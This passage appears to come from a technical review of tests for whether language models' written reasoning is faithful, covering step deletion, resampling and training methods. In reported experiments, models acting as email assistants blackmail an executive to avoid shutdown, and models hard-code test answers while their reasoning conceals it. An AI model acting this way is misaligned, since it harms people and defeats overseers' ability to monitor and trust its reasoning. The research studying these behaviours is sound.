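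Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared such metrics with human judgments of individual chains. They found that 69% of the chains marked unfaithful had led to wrong answers. Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any of the metrics, and among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance. Human judgments are a weak standard, since annotators may mark reasoning as unfaithful because it is bad. Still, the chains people distrusted mostly led to wrong answers, whereas the answer-change test gives its lowest scores to models that are usually right.

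### The SLRC score

Basu and Chakraborty combined step necessity and stand-alone sufficiency into one score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

A score of 1 means that deleting any step changes the answer and that no single step is enough to recover the original answer. A score of 0 means that no deletion changes the answer, or that every step is enough on its own.

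If each step of a chain reports one of the five cues in the toy rules, and the model applies its rule to those steps, the scores are:

| Rule | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| All-cues | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-cue | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The one-cue shortcut scores higher than the majority vote, which gets the lowest possible score. But SLRC rewards a lack of redundancy, not concentration as such. The all-cues rule, which relies equally on every cue, gets the highest score, and the shortcut's score falls to 0.09 if the chain has ten steps.

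Also, a shortcut scores 0.16 only if it runs through a written step. Suppose a model decides that a review is positive because it contains "superb", then writes five sentences of analysis that play no part in the verdict. Deleting any of them changes nothing, so SLRC is 0, which is the right score for a shortcut that bypasses the written reasoning. But a model that weighs all five steps and has more support than its verdict needs also scores 0.

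### Sixteen models on six tasks

Basu and Chakraborty (March 2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks: film reviews, grade-school mathematics, news topics, medical questions, common sense and science. They told each model to think step by step and treated each sentence of its response as a step.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
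|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |

SLRC is about 0.86 for o4-mini on both tasks and below 0.04 for the other three models. Basu and Chakraborty attribute high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which OpenAI used for o4-mini and DeepSeek used for its R1 models. Their main counterexample, the reasoning mode of Grok-4, scored low. But xAI had not disclosed how it trained this mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it as trained without such reinforcement learning based on its behavior, so its low score is not independent evidence for their explanation.

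The paper opens with the case of a 61-year-old man who has a mottled rash on his feet and a kidney injury two weeks after a heart procedure. Eosinophils make up 6% of his white blood cells. The model concludes that cholesterol crystals have blocked small blood vessels. Deleting the sentence about eosinophils would almost never change Claude's answer. Claude answered 93% of 486 medical questions correctly, and deleting a single step changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty see this as a failure of faithfulness. But the recent procedure, the rash and the kidney injury all point to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor who had considered the eosinophils would also keep the diagnosis without them.

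The test also leaves the original question in the prompt, so when Basu and Chakraborty delete a step from the analysis of a film review, the model can still read the whole review. A capable model can restore the missing consideration or judge the review from scratch, which lowers necessity and raises sufficiency even if the model used its reasoning the first time.

The highest scores are hard to interpret too. Film reviews have only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would change its answer after 50% of deletions and reproduce its original answer from 50% of single steps. Its SLRC would be 0.25, above the two DeepSeek-R1 models' scores of 0.22 and 0.21. With four news topics to choose from, random answers would give a necessity of 75% and a sufficiency of 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 75.8% and 24.7%, and only 36% of its answers were right. Basu and Chakraborty say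 the model genuinely reasoned its way to wrong conclusions, but nearly random answers would produce the same pattern.

When o4-mini was shown a film review and one sentence of its own analysis, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. A coin toss would have matched that verdict about half the time, so chance cannot explain the result. One possible explanation is that many replies were empty or unreadable and the software counted them as changed answers. A software error did inflate another score in the project. Claude's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted news topics. Without the raw replies, o4-mini's high score is weak evidence of genuine step-by-step reasoning.

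Attention measurements in smaller models add to these doubts. Basu and Chakraborty compared how strongly the final answer attended to the real chain and to the same chain with its sentences shuffled. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, they found no difference on mathematics, although the model's necessity score there was 55%. They interpret this to mean that a model can have many "necessary" steps without reading their content.

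### When reasoning helps but no single step matters

Basu and Chakraborty also compared accuracy with and without written reasoning. They call the reasoning "genuine" if it raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%, and "scaffolding" if it raises accuracy that much but necessity is lower. They call reasoning that passes neither threshold "decorative".

Basu and Chakraborty's most striking case of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics. Its accuracy was 2% when it answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first, but deleting a step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps while the specific steps are arbitrary.

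The earlier triangle problem, with legs of 5 and 12 cm, shows why this does not follow. Suppose a model solves it in two steps:

1. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm.
2. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

If a tester deletes step 1, step 2 still contains the 13 and the answer. If the tester deletes step 2, the model only has to add three numbers. The model can reach 30 either way, so necessity is 0. Either step, shown with the question, is also enough to reach 30, so stand-alone sufficiency is 1 and SLRC is 0. Yet a model that cannot do both calculations at once needs the chain, and it used the number in step 1 to write step 2. Written mathematics often repeats earlier results, so the model can easily fill the gap left by a single deletion.

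*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a related result for highly serial tasks, in which each stage depends on the one before. Replacing the whole chain with text that does not depend on the chain's content lowers the accuracy of any transformer (the standard design for language models) to a limit set by the task, however the model was trained. The chain's content as a whole is therefore indispensable, but any one sentence may not be.

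The 94-point gain may be inflated. On film reviews, Kimi got only 3% right when it answered directly, and 0% with other wordings of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty tried the other wordings to rule out a formatting problem, but a model that merely couldn't judge reviews would still get about 50% right by guessing between the two labels. Whatever produced those results could also have lowered Kimi's direct score in mathematics. The triangle example does not depend on the size of the gain.

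### The reply to the redundancy objection

Basu and Chakraborty recognize that redundant reasoning would look decorative on their test. They reply that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%. They conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a choice between "positive" and "negative".

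If necessity is at most 1/k, where k is the number of routes, then k is at most 1/necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore means there are at most 1,000 routes, and there could be only two. The paper gives this upper bound correctly just before it draws the opposite conclusion.

Two routes to the answer are also enough to explain the result. If each route is sufficient and they share no steps, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes and necessity is exactly 0, not 1/2. An average of 0.1% could come from a model that has two such routes on 999 of 1,000 reviews and, on the remaining review, a single route in which every step is necessary. The full review also stays in the prompt during the test, which gives the model a second route.

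The same mistake affects the results that Basu and Chakraborty consider plausible. They infer that another model, MiniMax-M2.5, has about three routes because its necessity is 37%. But a model with three sufficient routes on every review would have a necessity of 0, so 37% must be an average over cases in which some steps matter and others do not.

They also prove that necessity equals the average causal effect of deleting a step, if the model answers deterministically and treats the shortened chain as genuine reasoning. The result is correct, but it covers only deleting one step while all the others stay. As with Lewis's 1973 theory, an effect of zero could mean either that the step did nothing or that it had a backup.

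*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) starts from a different set of steps, a "core", which is the shortest part of a chain that still leads to the right answer and that the model could plausibly have written. Removing any step breaks the core. A chain in which no step is necessary can still contain a core. Similarly, under the majority rule, any three cues are enough, and when only three are kept, each is needed. Other tests, such as the True Thinking Score and resampling, deal with redundancy in different ways.

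### Evidence that some reasoning is unnecessary

Part of Basu and Chakraborty's case still holds because it does not depend on deleting single steps. On film reviews, writing out the reasoning changed accuracy by −1 percentage point for DeepSeek-V3.2, −5 for Claude and +6 for GPT-OSS-120B. This is good evidence that the models did not need the written reasoning, since they could evidently judge the reviews about as well without writing anything. Redundancy among the steps cannot explain this result.

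*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that many later steps are unnecessary. The researchers tracked the probability of each answer after every step and typically found a sharp change, often within a single step, from temporary guesses to a stable answer. The model kept writing, but the remaining steps didn't change the final answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. Because they measured probabilities, the researchers could detect effects too small to change an answer. Their results suggest that reasoning is often decorative after this change, but not before it.

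Written reasoning can describe how a model reached its answer accurately even if the model did not need the text. If a model reads a review, weighs the cast, the script and the ending internally, and then writes that it weighed these things, deleting the text will not change its verdict. The verdict would also stay the same if the model had relied on one word of the review and invented the rest of its explanation. A score of zero on a deletion test fits both cases, so people need further evidence before relying on the text, but the score does not show that the text is false.

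### Conflicting cues and close decisions

Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether the type of task affects necessity. They wrote 100 short examples of each of four kinds: reviews with one obvious cue, reviews with conflicting cues (such as terrible acting and a beautiful story), classification by three independent features, and arithmetic with three or four operations in a row. The table shows necessity for the three models they had labeled decorative.

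| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 8% | 3% | 18% |
| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% |
| Three features | 7% | 11% | 35% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 7% | 43% |

The paper concludes that conflicting cues make these models reason genuinely. The pattern is clear for DeepSeek and Claude, though GPT-OSS had higher necessity on two of the other tasks.

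A simpler explanation is that conflicting reviews are closer decisions. The same majority rule gives necessity and SLRC scores of 0 for a 5 to 0 review and 0.6 for a 3 to 2 review. DeepSeek and Claude may likewise have weighed the evidence in both kinds of review, with a smaller margin when the cues conflicted.

The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A better one would keep the number of cues fixed, vary the balance from 5–0 to 3–2, and record the model's confidence at each point. If closeness explains the result, necessity should rise as the balance narrows, even if the model's method stays the same. A model's score depends partly on whether the tester chose clear or ambiguous reviews.

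Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary raised necessity by only about 1 percentage point. Asking it to list the sentiment cues one by one made it depend more on its steps, raising necessity from 12% to 21%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

### Models that repair damaged reasoning

Deletion and corruption tests assume that a model uses the altered chain as written. If the model repairs the chain instead, it will give the same answer as before, and the test will count this as evidence that it ignored the step.

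von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured repair in nine open-weight reasoning models. They used problems that all the models had solved and interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points. They tried seven kinds of interruption, including wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations and checked whether at least five reached the right answer. Nearly all did in most conditions. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early interruptions did more harm.

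Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. Irrelevant or misleading text could also make the remaining reasoning more than 200% longer. A model that triples its reasoning after a false step has clearly reacted to that step, but a test that checks only the final answer would show no effect if the answer stayed the same.

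A model can also correct an error without writing the correction in its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three versions of DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school problems, the models reached the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases even though the reasoning left the error uncorrected. They corrected it explicitly in less than 6%. In one example, the reasoning ended with a wrong total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

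Phan and colleagues checked two other explanations. The effect persisted on new problems that the models could not have memorized. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again. Without inserted errors, though, the models recovered from faulty reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases.

Silent repair shows that an unchanged answer does not mean the model ignored its reasoning. But when the written reasoning gives $20 and the model answers $18, the text is not a full account of how the model reached its answer.

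Repair is also imperfect, and models often cannot report that reasoning has been edited. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models detected edits with very modest accuracy and struggled to say what had changed. They were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. However, a model may be able to compensate for an edit without noticing it. If someone deletes the first step of the triangle problem, the model can read the 13 in the second step without knowing that anything is missing.

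If repair becomes more reliable as models improve, better models will score as less faithful on tests of this kind. For example, a model that depends on every step but repairs 90% of the damage would have a necessity of 10%, compared with 100% if it repaired nothing. Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning of larger models was less faithful, which may be partly because larger models repair more reliably and partly because they can do more without reasoning.

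### Training models to depend on their steps

Basu and Chakraborty propose making necessity a training goal. During reinforcement learning, their method drops a random step, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same. A model that followed the majority rule would be penalized in every clear case. It could earn the reward by switching to the all-cues rule, but it would then reject reviews that praise four things out of five.

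Basu and Chakraborty tried the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 mathematics problems. The average reward was −0.141, compared with −0.343 for a model trained only to give correct answers. A second version, which adds a safeguard against losing necessity, reached −0.129. Each method earned its reward for different things, so these numbers do not show which model was more accurate, although the paper describes them as measuring task performance. Basu and Chakraborty report neither accuracy nor SLRC after training, and they acknowledge that SLRC still needs to be measured in larger trained models.

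The safeguard could not have had any effect, because it requires a Kullback-Leibler divergence to stay above −0.05, and this divergence is never negative. The divergence measures how much deleting a step changes the answer probabilities. It stayed at about 0.0000035, which if anything suggests that deleting steps still made almost no difference.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report fuller results for a related method in *LIFT*. They replace a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measure how much less likely its original answer becomes. The score is the fall in the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, so a score of 3 means the answer is about 20 times less likely. They then train the model on the continuations that the replacement disrupted, leaving out those with scores above 8, which were typically incoherent. They also leave out those with scores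 below 0.5, in which the model had typically ignored the replacement or corrected itself, so the method selects against self-correction.

Scores rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. They also rose on two measures that LIFT does not train for directly, one of which cuts the reasoning off partway. So the models came to depend more on their written reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues kept most of the accuracy by also training on correct answers, and they report no significant change in it. However, one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 41%, compared with 50% for a version trained only on answers.

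Reducing the weight on correct answers exposed the tradeoff. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics problems.

| Weight on correct answers | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.33 | 87% |
| Half | 1.81 | 82% |
| None | 3.14 | 39% |

Anyone choosing among these three versions by faithfulness score alone would pick the one that gets most problems wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, the model must judge whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. The question includes the facts that funerals are somber and typically involve no dancing. Before training, replacing any step had no effect on the model's answer. After training, each replacement made the right answer about 20 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues present this as an improvement because the steps now influence the answer. But the question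 still contained everything the model needed, so training had also made the model easier to mislead with an irrelevant fact. They warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is.

Basu and Chakraborty found a hint of the same problem in models not trained for necessity. They showed each model its own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether it agreed. Models with higher SLRC tended to agree more often (rank correlation 0.53). Basu and Chakraborty suggest that these models take in the misleading text because they process what they read. The score may also partly measure how easily a model changes its answer, which would produce the same correlation. With only 11 models and a p-value of 0.09, the correlation could be due to chance.

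## Tests of written reasoning that allow for redundancy

Suppose a model has to find 20% of 50% of 80, and it writes:

1. 50% of 80 is 40.
2. 20% of 40 is 8.
3. To check: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
4. 0.1 × 80 = 8.

The chain reaches 8 by two separate routes. If a tester deletes any one step, the model can still get 8 from the others, so necessity and SLRC are both 0. Several newer tests avoid single deletions and treat the check in steps 3 and 4 differently.

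### Altering the context as well as the step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step twice to calculate a True Thinking Score (TTS). They first leave the preceding steps intact and alter only the step itself, usually by adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers. They then alter the numbers in all the preceding steps and again compare the original step with its altered version. Each time, the model has to answer at once, after the words "The final result is", and they record the probability of its original answer. If P(context, step) is that probability, then

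TTS = ½ × ( |P(intact, intact) − P(intact, altered)| + |P(altered, intact) − P(altered, altered)| ).

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when the rest of the context is intact. The second measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the context is damaged, so a backup step can also get credit. Because both differences are absolute values, a step that pushes the model toward a wrong answer counts as much as a helpful one.

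In the percentage example, TTS credits both routes if the model answers 8 whenever an intact step leaves 8 at most one calculation away. Altering step 4 alone then has no effect, but when steps 1 to 3 are altered too, the model answers 8 only if step 4 is intact, so step 4 has a TTS of ½. Steps 2 and 3 also score ½, and step 1 scores 1 because nothing before it could replace it.

TTS gives lower scores to evidence that a model pools. The table shows TTS for the four toy rules, where each written step reports one cue and altering a step removes its cue.

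| Rule | SLRC | Average TTS |
|---|---|---|
| One-cue | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| All-cues | 1 | 0.1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0.1 |
| Any-cue | 0 | 0.6 |

Under the majority rule, only the third step gets any credit, because the model has to answer right after each step and the third cue completes the majority. The one-cue shortcut scores twice as high on average. However, the real test records probabilities rather than verdicts. With the moderately steep logistic curve from the earlier film-review example, the fifth step under the majority rule would score about 0.04, well above Zhao and colleagues' cutoff for a decorative step, which is 0.005 or less.

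### Decorative steps and spare steps

The eleven models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They were Nemotron-1.5B, versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, three Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, two Nemotron 3 models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.6. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative by this measure. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super, which had the highest average score. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

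Some of these steps could still be redundant. In the percentage problem, one of the paper's own examples, the model reaches 8, writes that it will verify the answer another way, and multiplies 0.2 by 0.5. This step scored below 0.005, although the idealized model above would give it ½. The low score fits three explanations. The model may have ignored its check, as Zhao and colleagues believe. It may have been able to work out the answer from the question, which stays intact throughout, so that no alteration mattered. Or, when it had to answer right after writing 0.1, it may have repeated the altered total from the first route, even though the check would have influenced it once step 4 was written.

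Better evidence comes from cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. A working backup would have corrected the answer. Zhao and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity at these checks in the direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. This corrected up to about 51% of the answers, so at least some of the checks contained information that the model could have used but didn't.

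They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron 3 Super's chains, and the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. But as in the triangle problem, the model may have needed some of the removed steps to write the ones that remained.

A training experiment avoids this problem. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron 3 Nano still solved 88% of the MATH test problems, while its average chain fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third (the paper mistakenly calls it 66%). The trained model had to find its answers without writing the missing steps, so it evidently didn't need many of them.

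Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, distinguish whether a step served no purpose when the model wrote it from whether the model can reach the answer without it. They measure only whether the model can reach the answer without it. For each correct chain, they found the shortest opening section after which the model could give the right answer, and counted every later step as redundant. Across four models and two sets of mathematics problems, 61 to 93% of steps were redundant on average. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains.

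These figures probably overstate how early the models settled on their answers. A correct answer after the first step counts even if the model would have given a different answer after the second. By this measure, any check of a correct answer is redundant, including the one in the percentage chain.

### Letting the model write a different sentence

Altered numbers leave a model with text it would probably not have written. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model write its own replacement for a sentence. They generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, and from the second set they use only those whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. A sentence's importance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets, which is 0 if they are identical.

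In one of their examples, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit needs only three. The model's 13th sentence sets out a plan to convert the number to decimal, which leads it to the right answer. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. A test that makes the model answer immediately misses the rise, because the model has only started on the conversion. TTS also makes the model answer immediately, so it may undervalue plans in the same way.

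The same difference appeared across the 20 chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Calculations had the largest effects when the model had to answer immediately, but plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effects with resampling.

Resampling measures whether writing a sentence changed the final answer. In the percentage chain, no step would have any importance if the model always reached 8. Without step 1, it could start with the other method, and after step 2 its answer is already fixed. The answer is overdetermined, and Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis does not fully handle overdetermination. They reduced it by choosing problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time, since every sentence would score 0 on a problem it always solves.

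The base-16 chain also shows why a second method can be valuable even when it usually changes nothing. The model's two methods disagreed, so it rechecked its arithmetic and found the mistake in the first. If the first method had also given 19, the same check would have scored close to 0.

Resampling can also measure how much a sentence raises the probability of each later sentence. In the percentage chain, step 3 makes step 4 much more likely. Measuring this effect would show that the two steps belong to one route, even if the final answer depends on neither.

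### Ideas that return and edits that fade

A sentence can also look unimportant because the model writes the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the chain. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of interventions this takes, and they measure the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

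They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences had clearly larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between sentence types.

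The high scores for planning are partly a result of selection. Continuations that never mention a plan to threaten the executive will contain fewer threats, whatever made the model drop the plan. Such selection should exaggerate effects, which makes the near-zero result for self-preservation more convincing. But as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, the result concerns what the models wrote, and their internal computation could differ.

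In the percentage chain, resilience would show that the model keeps returning to "50% of 80 is 40". But even when that idea is permanently removed, the model can still multiply 0.2 by 0.5 and reach 8. The method allows for repetition of an idea but not for a different route to the same answer.

Macar and colleagues also compared artificial edits with resampling. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns into reasoning chains about blackmail and whistleblowing. These sentences were handwritten or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. Their effects on the final decision were mostly close to zero and unstable. Resampled sentences, which the model generated at the same point in the chain, had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

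The difference was smaller immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the artificial sentences changed the model's plan in 62 to 65% of cases, compared with 67% for resampled ones. The artificial sentences had no visible effect in 25 to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for resampled ones. Models often ignored the artificial sentences or soon overrode them.

The mistakes Lanham and colleagues inserted and the altered numbers in TTS are artificial edits too. In one example from Zhao and colleagues' paper, the alteration turns a correct trigonometric check into obvious nonsense. A model that ignores the altered step may still have used the original, so some steps counted as decorative may have scored low because of the edit.

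### Hiding the whole chain

Redundancy between steps stops mattering if a tester removes all of them together. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat the prompt, the chain and the answer as a path along which information travels. They require three things of a faithful chain:

- Sufficiency: the chain alone largely determines the answer. They measure this by how uncertain another model is about the answer after reading the chain.
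- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds little information about the answer.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain.

One of their measures of necessity compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the chain:

KL necessity = KL divergence of p(answer | prompt, chain) from p(answer | prompt).

For the percentage chain, this removes both written routes at once, but the score will still be 0 if the model can solve the problem directly from the question.

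Their alternative uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the model's representation of each token. Gradient necessity is the chain's share of the total sensitivity. Because it is a share, it does not have to fall to zero when the model is nearly certain. But it adds up the sensitivity of every token in the chain, so a longer chain can get a higher share even if each token matters less.

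To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where adding a hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so the researchers took Qwen3-8B to be more faithful. The gradient measures and the measure of sufficiency gave the same ranking, but KL necessity reversed it. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL necessity is unreliable on its own for comparing the faithfulness of models.

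But the criterion is a poor test of necessity. If a model writes that a professor favors B and that it will therefore answer B, the chain accurately reports the hint's influence. When a tester hides the chain, though, the hint is still in the prompt and the model can still answer B, so necessity is correctly close to 0. Acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, and Jia and colleagues say that the three properties are logically independent. KL necessity may therefore have measured necessity correctly. Also, with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

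The same framework led to four changes to reinforcement learning, all of which leave the reward alone and modify how the model learns from it:

- The update mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt when the training program calculates the update.
- The gradient mask lets the answer draw on the prompt but prevents training from strengthening that connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
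- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt during the update and trains the model to withstand this.

In one experiment, models earned rewards for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. Under every training method, they learned to pass nearly all of these tests, often by hard-coding the expected answers, but passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After standard training, their written reasoning almost never revealed the hard-coding. CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask made the reasoning much more likely to reveal it, but the gradient mask did not. On ordinary mathematics problems, CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of standard training.

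These methods exposed the shortcut but did not remove it. They act on the chain as a whole, so they do not penalize it for containing two routes, unlike Basu and Chakraborty's proposed reward for step necessity. They do discourage the model from using the prompt as a backup for its written reasoning.

### Edits that exaggerate a step's effect

So far, the main danger has been that a test misses reasoning the model used. Editing text can also cause the opposite error, where a test credits a step the model didn't use. If a tester changes step 4 of the percentage chain to "0.1 × 80 = 9", the model may answer 9 because that is the last thing it read, even if step 4 played no part in the original answer. The edit shows only that the step can influence the model, not that it influenced the original answer.

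Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, measured this difference with lookup puzzles made of invented words. The model solves each puzzle by following a chain of two to six facts of the form "the *r* of X is Y" and writing down each result. For every step, the researchers made a second version of the puzzle in which that step has a different result and leads to a different, known answer.

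They then tried to produce that answer in two ways. In the text test, they replaced the written result and let the model continue. In the activation patching test, they left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal activity at that step with its activity from the second version. A step counted as used only if the model gave the predicted new answer.

For Qwen3-4B, text editing produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. On matched cases, the gap was 11.4 percentage points, with 111 answers changing only under text editing and 14 only under patching. The gap was largest for two-step puzzles, at 20.2 points, and fell to 6.6 points for six-step ones. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also scored higher under text editing, by 9.9 points.

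Some of the gap may come from the limits of patching. As a control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write a new chain, but even then it gave the predicted answer in only 83% of cases. Patching also leaves the original word available to the model's earliest layers.

They recommend treating scores from text editing as upper bounds on faithfulness. That is reasonable for their puzzles, which have a single route where every step is needed, but it fails when a chain contains backups. If a tester changes step 2 of the percentage chain to "20% of 40 is 9" but leaves the check in place, the model can still answer 8, and the score will understate how much the model used step 2. The same kind of edit can therefore overstate the model's use of one step and understate its use of another in the same chain.

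### Testing the tests

Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by changing the facts a model relies on. For example, they tell one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies answer that she is not a singer, but an explanation that mentions research is faithful only to the first. Zaman and Srivastava use the term causal diagnosticity for how often a metric scores the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would score 0.5.

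They tested two models on four tasks, using graded versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests among others.

| Metric | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the chain with dots | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Cutting the chain short | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Replacing the whole chain with dots was the only metric that beat chance for both models on every task. It is also the metric least affected by redundancy between steps, since it removes every step. Its success depended on recording probabilities. When the researchers checked only whether the answer changed, it scored between 0.44 and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B.

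Most of the test explanations give a single reason, so this result doesn't show that the metric handles redundancy well. The closest case to redundancy is a task with analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France". A model can complete it using the fact that both cities are capitals, or merely that each is in the country named. The edits worked poorly on this task. The model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs.

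Angdembay and colleagues checked a graded step-removal metric against human labels and found that it tended to score unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones. A randomly chosen faithful chain outscored a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 34.9% of the time, and 33.3% of the time when both had led to correct answers. Among chains with correct answers, faithful ones averaged 0.23 and after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.41. The researchers suggest that a model that actually solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, as we would expect if its reasoning were redundant.

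They did not test that explanation directly. They also found the reversal in a separate set of chains, labeled by experiment using answers that had changed after a hint. But the genuine chains in that set came from problems the models could already solve, so those chains were likely to survive deletions. The best detector on the human labels was a language model that simply read the chains. It ranked pairs correctly 78% of the time, but it cannot tell a true account from an equally convincing false one.

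None of the benchmarks examined here identifies which chains contain redundant but genuine reasoning, though the 682 chains that people labeled faithful and correct probably include many. Researchers could create known examples by adapting Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's puzzles so that each answer has two independent routes. They could then patch one route, the other, or both, and check which metrics detect that the model used both routes.

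A score also depends on which chains researchers include. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examine the practice of keeping only correct answers. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct, and A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an intervention. The average of A among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], where E means the average over all cases. Subtracting the overall average, E[A], gives

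gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the two kinds of success tend to occur together. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 scored 50.7% over all answers and 58.1% over correct ones, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was positive for all four models that made mistakes, but statistically significant for only two. Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in these runs. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of the gap.

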